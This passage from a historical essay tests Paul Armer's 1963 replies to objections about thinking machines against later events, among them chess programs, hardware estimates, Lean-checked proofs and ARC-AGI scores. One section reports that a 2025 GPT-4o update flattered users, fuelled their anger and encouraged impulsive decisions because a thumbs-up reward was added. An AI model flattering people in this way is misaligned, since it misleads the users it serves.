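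Papert's most useful contribution was a list of four kinds of barrier. Some things are impossible for any finite machine. Others are impossible until there is a better theory, enough money, or enough talented people. Dreyfus had contrasted slow work on machines that read print with rapid progress towards the moon. Papert replied that the moon project had about 10,000 times the research budget, and that several dozen kinds of print reader were already on sale. The difficulty was making them read more cheaply than a human typist.

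In 1972 Dreyfus expanded his case into a book, *What Computers Can't Do*, whose preface praised him for entering a technical field "as a critical layman". Papert had already concluded that the problem was that Dreyfus was a layman. But Papert was better at finding mistakes than at showing that existing methods would succeed. Dreyfus was most pessimistic about understanding language and recognising ordinary objects, and programs built from hand-written rules made slow progress on both for decades after Papert's memo.

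### Neural networks on digital computers

Machines eventually became good at these tasks in a way that neither man had expected. McCorduck describes a 2012 lecture in China at which Rick Rashid, who ran Microsoft's research division, used software that turned his spoken English into text with an error rate of about seven per cent. The software then translated the text into Chinese and spoke it in a simulation of his voice. Neural networks running on digital computers have since learned to translate, solve riddles and recognise faces, disproving Dreyfus's claim that a machine capable of such things could not be digital.

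The reason lies in a distinction Dreyfus drew in his own paper between a physical process and a computer's calculation of it. He accepted that a digital computer could in principle calculate any physical process, including those in the brain. For example, a computer can calculate in discrete steps how a chemical solution settles into equilibrium, although the solution itself does not search or follow rules. Dreyfus thought this was impractical for the brain, because nobody knew its equations and solving them would take far too long. Neural network researchers did not need those equations, because they used digital computers to calculate much simpler networks, which they trained on examples. The computer still does exact arithmetic, but no programmer has to list the traits of a face or the facts that might affect a horse race.

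Dreyfus quoted the mathematician Claude Shannon's hope for a computer whose "natural operation is in terms of patterns, concepts, and vague similarities". Shannon thought this might require a new type of machine, but researchers have since built something close to it as a program that runs on conventional computers.

Dreyfus was much closer to right about hand-written rules. The textbook authors Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig joked, in a remark McCorduck repeats, that a more accurate title for his book would be *What First-Order Logical Rule-Based Systems Without Learning Can't Do*. His comparison of AI with alchemy also turned out better than he intended, because the alchemists' goal was possible even though their method was wrong. He noted that people did eventually make gold from lead, but only after they gave up alchemy and worked at the level of chemistry or of the nucleus.

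Papert's record is also mixed. He mocked "romantic" cyberneticists who expected intelligence to emerge from randomly connected, self-organising machines, but modern networks do start with random connection strengths and organise themselves through training. He predicted more accurately that an intelligent system would have to be large, and that money and people would be the main obstacles. Modern networks are large and expensive to train.

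Armer's position holds up well, partly because he had claimed so little. He did not argue for a strictly digital approach, and the change of method did not affect his idea of a continuum. He was also right that the machines of 1963 were not close to any boundary.

Recent work on the uneven abilities of AI models is a harder test of Armer's many-dimensional picture. In *A Definition of AGI*, Dan Hendrycks and colleagues (2025) compared AI models with a well-educated adult on ten abilities taken from a theory of human intelligence, each worth a tenth of the total score. GPT-4 scored 27 per cent and GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, scored 57 per cent. GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing, but none for storing new long-term memories.

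The total depends on the weights, as Armer's scheme implies. If long-term storage counted for half the score and the other nine abilities shared the rest equally, GPT-5's score would drop from 57 per cent to about 32 without any change in what it can do. Newer models are more capable, but somebody still has to choose the weights. The ten abilities are all human ones, and a model gets no extra credit for exceeding the human level. Scoring this way brings back the editors' single milestone and leaves out the parts of Armer's space where machines have surpassed people or developed in some other direction.

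The profile gives Dreyfus some support, because it shows that success in one area need not carry over to another. But GPT-5 did best at reading and writing, which belong to the non-formal area where he placed the gaps. People are nevertheless citing his argument again. Constructing Modern Knowledge's *Why Is A 60-Year-Old AI Argument Suddenly Everywhere?* attributes part of its appeal to the enthusiasm and investment surrounding AI, which make citing an early sceptic feel like a "well-earned vindication". That description may be fair to his complaints about exaggeration, but it is much too generous to what he said about digital computers.

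### Armer in the histories

Historians seldom discuss "Attitudes Toward Intelligent Machines" itself. They usually mention Armer as the man at RAND who hired Dreyfus and then had to decide what to do with the paper Dreyfus wrote, "Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence." That paper quotes Armer's essay, and its few pages on the continuum remain among the most serious criticism the essay has received. Many people who know Dreyfus's paper have probably never read the essay.

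McCorduck's *Machines Who Think* (1979) is the most influential popular history of the field. It includes a chapter on the quarrel, "L'Affaire Dreyfus", in a part called "Resistance", and presents the quarrel as a case study in how committed people find what they expect to find. Neither Armer nor his essay appears in the book's detailed table of contents. In McCorduck's memoir, a chapter on the field's dissenters describes Dreyfus at length but omits Armer, although another chapter's title includes the phrase "an Intelligence Continuum".

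McCorduck knew the people she wrote about very well, which is both the strength of her work and its main weakness. When she interviewed Dreyfus in 1976, she asked why AI researchers made him so angry. He suggested that he might be attacking in them what he most disliked in himself, an excess of rationality. A more distant historian probably would not have got that answer. But she also had Newell, Simon and Minsky read her final manuscript, and Joseph Weizenbaum, an MIT computer scientist and critic of AI, phoned her to say that this showed whose side she was on. She replied that they had read it only for technical content, and that she had begun as a neutral observer and become excited by the project. Dreyfus later refused to let her reuse her quotations from his book and talked of suing her. The anniversary edition omits them, so the original is the better source for his side of the quarrel.

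Philip Mirowski, a historian of economics, made a broader criticism in 2003, arguing that McCorduck largely adopted Simon's view of the field and did not disclose how much her friendships at Carnegie Mellon had influenced the book. In his view, she presented the history of AI as the fulfilment of an ancient dream of building minds, and passed over its origins in operations research and RAND's central role. Her own interviews contained evidence for this. Shaw had told her that he saw AI as a way to overcome the limits of operations research, but she did not follow it up. Mirowski also thought she had neglected the practical side of the field, which aimed to help people do their work better. Dreyfus had recommended something similar in 1965, when he imagined a chess player who would pick out a promising line and leave the machine to count out the alternatives.

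If Mirowski is right, the usual history of AI says little about people like Armer. A history of famous thinkers and their programs would mention him only for hiring Dreyfus. A history of RAND would also have to cover who ran the computers, brought in new researchers and argued for the work in public. But even Mirowski, who wanted historians to restore RAND's place in the story, did not mention Armer when he argued for it.

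## Armer's answers to seven objections, tested against later events

Dreyfus attacked Armer's continuum but mostly left alone the essay's answers to seven objections to intelligent machines. Several of those answers are well reasoned but poorly supported, because the programs Armer could cite in 1963 were weak.

### Invidious comparison and superexcellence

An invidious comparison judges machines in general by how a current machine performs on a task that people do better. For example, a critic in 1960 could point to how badly computers played chess. But on the continuum, a machine that is behind on one dimension may be ahead on another. And a gap in 1960 is not evidence of a gap in 1970 unless the critic can explain why it would persist.

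The objection from superexcellence raises the standard for machines from an ordinary person to the best. One discussant demanded that a machine prove Fermat's last theorem, which holds that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ for any whole number n greater than 2. Fermat had written this in the margin of a book around 1637, and nobody had yet proved it. Armer replied that by this test no human could think either.

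Armer's reply is effective against the claim that proving the theorem is necessary for thinking. It leaves open whether a proof would be sufficient, and a negativist could reasonably have said that a machine that proved the theorem would change his mind.

Andrew Wiles presented a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in June 1993. Two months into the checking, a reviewer's question exposed a serious gap. Wiles took a year to repair it, working part of that time with his former student Richard Taylor, and published the proof in 1995. Taken literally, the discussant's test would count only Wiles, and possibly Taylor, as able to think.

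In September 2026 Anthropic released a version that its model Claude had written in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. Dozens of copies of Claude worked on it for 11 days and produced 13 million lines. Early attempts failed because the copies lost track of one another's work. The copies succeeded after the researchers gave them a shared map of intermediate theorems, from which each could choose what to prove next. Campaigne had described a similar use of intermediate goals in 1964.

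This would probably not have satisfied the discussant, because Claude was following a published simplification of Wiles's argument. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London who was already running a five-year project on the theorem, checked the code and congratulated Anthropic. He also wrote in Xena's *FLT* (2026) that mathematicians learned "essentially nothing" new about the theorem from the work. He thought it mattered because machines could now check thousands of pages of existing mathematics.

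The Riemann hypothesis is a better test, since no human proof existed for a machine to follow. Bernhard Riemann proposed it in 1859, and it concerns where the zeta function equals zero, which governs how the prime numbers are distributed. Claude tried to prove it in the summer of 2026 and failed, although, according to Anthropic, it raised the proven share of zeros that obey the hypothesis from at least 41.6 per cent to at least 67.2 per cent. In August, Howlett correctly reported in *Scientific American*, in *No, Anthropic's AI didn't just solve math's hardest problem*, that the prize was still unclaimed. It would have been an invidious comparison to conclude from this that machines could not prove the hypothesis, and a machine did prove it within about three months.

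On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis that he had made with Claude. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, reports that it is 17 million lines of Lean, probably more than people have ever written in the language. The volunteers who maintain Lean and its mathematical library certified the proof the next day. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean community blog, 2026) explains that dozens of people had compiled the code, two tools had confirmed that it proved the right statement, and several independent programs had checked the reasoning.

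A stubborn discussant could still give the credit to Alpöge, who had guided Claude for months. That is harder to argue for the 377 results OpenAI released in October. Torres (2026) notes in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* that most of them came from a single prompt. Early in December an unnamed OpenAI model also disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, which held that any space that matches the four-dimensional sphere under continuous deformation also matches it under smooth deformation. One exception was enough to refute it, and GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026) reports that Lean accepted the proof that one exists. Machines have therefore met the demand for superexcellence in mathematics, though Armer's reply would be just as sound if they had failed.

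### Definition and stipulation

Two of the objections depend on how "thinking" is defined. A negativist can define it as something only living beings do, or can say, once a machine has performed a task, that the task never required thought. Building a better machine cannot refute either argument, so neither one predicts anything. Someone who reserves the word for living beings can still accept every forecast the positivists made about what machines would do.

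Mortimer Taube, a librarian who had founded an information-retrieval company, came close to an argument from definition in *Computers and Common Sense* (1961), the longest negativist work of the period. Taube argued that mechanical translation was impossible in principle because computers can only carry out formal procedures and translation depends on meaning, which is not formal. Richard Laing and Walter Reitman reviewed the book in 1962. Reitman, who reviewed it for *Science*, was hardly neutral, since he was a psychologist at Carnegie and a colleague of Newell and Simon.

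Taube's argument, unlike a pure definition, could be tested. It implied that computers, which carry out only formal procedures, could not translate well, but they now do. Taube could reply that they translate without grasping any meaning, but then he would have to give up his claim that translation requires grasping it.

### False attribution: must a chess machine look at everything?

The economist E. M. Hugh-Jones, who edited a book on automation in the 1950s, said that a chess machine must review every possibility before it moves, while a human player sees at once that most moves are pointless. Armer called this a false attribution because machines need not use this method, and he cited the chess program of Newell, Shaw and Simon as a counterexample.

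The program was heuristic and organised around goals, such as keeping its pieces level with the opponent's and controlling the centre of the board. Each goal proposed a few moves that might serve it. The program examined only those moves, and followed each line of play until the position was quiet enough to judge. This refutes Hugh-Jones, because it shows that a machine can select which moves to examine. But the program lost to a ten-year-old novice, so it was poor evidence that such selection was a good way for a machine to play.

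For the next forty years the best chess machines moved closer to the method Hugh-Jones had described. In 1997 Deep Blue could examine about 200 million positions per second, or 36 billion in three minutes. If each player has about 35 legal moves at every turn, covering every possibility takes about 1.8 billion positions for six turns and 64 billion for seven, counting White's and Black's turns separately. Three minutes was therefore more than enough for six turns, but only enough for a little over half the positions in seven. Deep Blue searched further than this because it could skip any line that was already provably worse than another, and it followed some forcing lines much deeper. So even the most famous example of brute force did not review every possibility, though it was far closer to Hugh-Jones's machine than to Armer's.

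DeepMind's AlphaZero, introduced in 2017, brought back selective search in a form that worked. It learned chess by playing millions of games against itself. Its neural network estimates which side is winning in a position and gives each legal move a probability of being worth examining. The search then spends most of its time on the moves with higher probabilities. DeepMind reported in 2018 that AlphaZero examined about 60,000 positions per second, against 60 million for Stockfish, the leading conventional program. In a 1,000-game match between them, AlphaZero won 155 games, lost six and drew the rest.

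AlphaZero examined about 3,300 times fewer positions per second than Deep Blue, but it did not do 3,300 times less work, because running each position through its large neural network took far more arithmetic than Deep Blue's specialised chips used. Armer was right that machines can be selective, but the programs he admired selected moves by rules that people had written. Selective search needed learned judgment to beat fast exhaustive search at the highest level.

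### False extrapolation: Niagara and the cubic foot

In 1954 a writer named John Troll estimated that a computer with as many parts as the human brain would need the Empire State Building to house it and the power of Niagara Falls to run it. Armer objected that Troll was assuming future computers would be built from the components of the day. He foresaw a machine of the same complexity that would occupy one cubic foot and use a "trivial" amount of power.

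If anything, Troll's estimate was too low for vacuum tubes. ENIAC, the US Army's computer of 1945, had about 18,000 tubes and drew some 150 kilowatts, or roughly eight watts per tube. The brain has about 86 billion neurons, and at one tube per neuron a machine would need about 700 gigawatts. The power stations on both banks of the Niagara can generate a little under five. Even with ten billion neurons, a common estimate in the 1950s, the tubes would need more than 80 gigawatts.

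Transistors greatly reduced the space and power required. Nvidia's B200, an AI chip announced in 2024, contains 208 billion of them, more than two for every neuron in the brain. It fits in one hand and draws about a kilowatt, as much as a small electric heater. By this count, Armer's cubic foot was more space than necessary.

Comparing the number of transistors with the number of neurons is misleading because a neuron does more than a transistor. A transistor is a switch that one signal turns on or off, whereas a neuron receives signals through thousands of connections, called synapses, whose strengths change with experience. The neuron's response depends on where and when the signals arrive. In 2021, David Beniaguev and colleagues reported that an artificial neural network needed five to eight layers of units to imitate a detailed simulation of a single neuron from the cortex well. Each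 of those units requires many transistors.

Synapses give a somewhat fairer comparison, since they correspond roughly to the adjustable numbers in a neural network. The brain has at least 100 trillion. Storing one byte for each would take 100 terabytes, and a B200 has about 0.19 terabytes of fast memory, so more than 500 chips would be needed. They would fill about seven cabinets and draw half a megawatt before cooling, compared with about 20 watts for the brain. The cabinets would take up much more than Armer's cubic foot and the electricity bill would not be trivial, but the power needed is only about a ten-thousandth of Niagara's output.

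Armer therefore identified Troll's mistake correctly and was roughly right about the components, but he did not foresee that people would use cheaper components to build much larger machines. The largest AI data centres now draw a gigawatt or more, at least a fifth of what the Niagara stations can generate. Meta has said that one it is building in Louisiana could grow to five gigawatts, which would take the stations' entire output. Such a centre holds hundreds of thousands of chips, which train new models and answer millions of users at once, so its power use does not show that Troll was right about a single artificial brain.

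### The obedient slave

The last of the seven objections is that a computer does only what it is told to do. It goes back to Ada Lovelace, who wrote in 1843 that Charles Babbage's planned Analytical Engine could not originate anything. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing answered her partly by proposing machines that learn, whose teachers would often have little idea of what was going on inside them. Armer similarly pointed to the originality that programs had already shown.

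Whether the objection is true depends on what "told" means. A computer running a neural network carries out every arithmetical operation exactly as its program specifies, so in this sense it does what it is told. But nobody specifies the network's replies to users. Its developers choose the training examples and which results to reward, and training adjusts billions of numbers to increase the rewards.

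One clear example is OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT. The new version flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began to withdraw it after three days. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company explained that it had added a reward based on whether users clicked "thumbs up" or "thumbs down". People tend to approve of answers that agree with them, and the new reward seems to have weakened another one that had kept flattery in check. The update had done well in automated tests and in a trial with a small number of users, but a few expert testers had said that the model felt slightly off.

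GPT-4o flattered users because its reward had trained it to, but its developers had not wanted that result, which also supports Wiener's warning about control. The objection accurately describes how a processor works, but the negativists were wrong to use it as a limit on what a machine can do. Armer was right about this when his best examples were checkers and elementary logic. Alpöge's proof is a larger example, since Claude wrote much more of it than anyone could have dictated.

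### Moving thresholds

Armer's opponents could answer every refutation by moving the threshold, as in Meszar's remark. Armer challenged them to name a clearly defined task in advance, which would have prevented this.

The reaction to the proof of the Riemann hypothesis shows that it can be hard to tell a moving threshold from a reasonable demand. De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, argue that a proof should be intelligible to people. A mathematician who follows a proof has her own reasons to believe the theorem, without trusting anyone else, and nobody can follow 17 million lines of Lean. Written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages. They acknowledge that many people regard a fully formal proof as the gold standard, and suggest that the flood of formal proofs from AI may lead mathematicians to "articulate a new ideal".

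Mathematicians wanted to understand proofs long before Lean existed, and they have good reason to want ideas they can use elsewhere, even if setting a new ideal just after machines have met the old one looks like moving the threshold. But it would be a mistake to treat a lack of explanation as a lack of proof, or as a sign that finding the proof took no intelligence. The lack of explanation may also be temporary. Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) describes how human experts had already explained an AI proof of a weaker statement, the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, by October.

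Buzzard had done what Armer recommended. Eight days before Alpöge's announcement, he published four questions to ask about any proof checked in Lean: whether the formal statement means what mathematicians think it means, whether the code compiles, whether it proves that statement, and whether it exploits a fault in the checker. The volunteers who certified the proof worked through these questions, so nobody could accuse them of choosing a standard to suit the result.

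The ARC-AGI tests apply Armer's idea to intelligence more generally. François Chollet, an AI researcher, designed the first in 2019 around puzzles that are easy for ordinary people but hard for machines. In ARC-AGI-2, the 2025 version, the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids and must infer the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. Chollet and colleagues reported in May 2025 that OpenAI's o3 model scored 3 per cent. By November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 95.8 per cent.

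The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the tests, had already released ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026. It replaces the grids with small interactive games without instructions, so the player has to work out the goal and how to reach it. People could solve all the games, and the leading models scored below 1 per cent.

Each version of the ARC series has fixed tasks and a human result for comparison, and the old scores stand when a new version appears. This distinguishes the series from simply moving the threshold whenever machines master a test. Chollet has also said that the series should end when people can no longer invent tasks that are easy for them and hard for AI, the point at which he thinks general intelligence will have arrived. Armer's challenge had no such stopping point, so a negativist could have kept answering it with new tasks indefinitely.

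Even when a milestone is fixed in advance, people can disagree about whether a machine has reached it. In November 2026 GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100 per cent on ARC-AGI-3 with a test setup adapted to OpenAI's models, but 70.3 per cent with the standard one, according to ARC Prize results quoted by the writer Zvi Mowshowitz. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79 per cent with the standard setup. The ranking of the two models therefore depends on how much help a machine is allowed, which Armer's opponents would also have needed to settle in advance.
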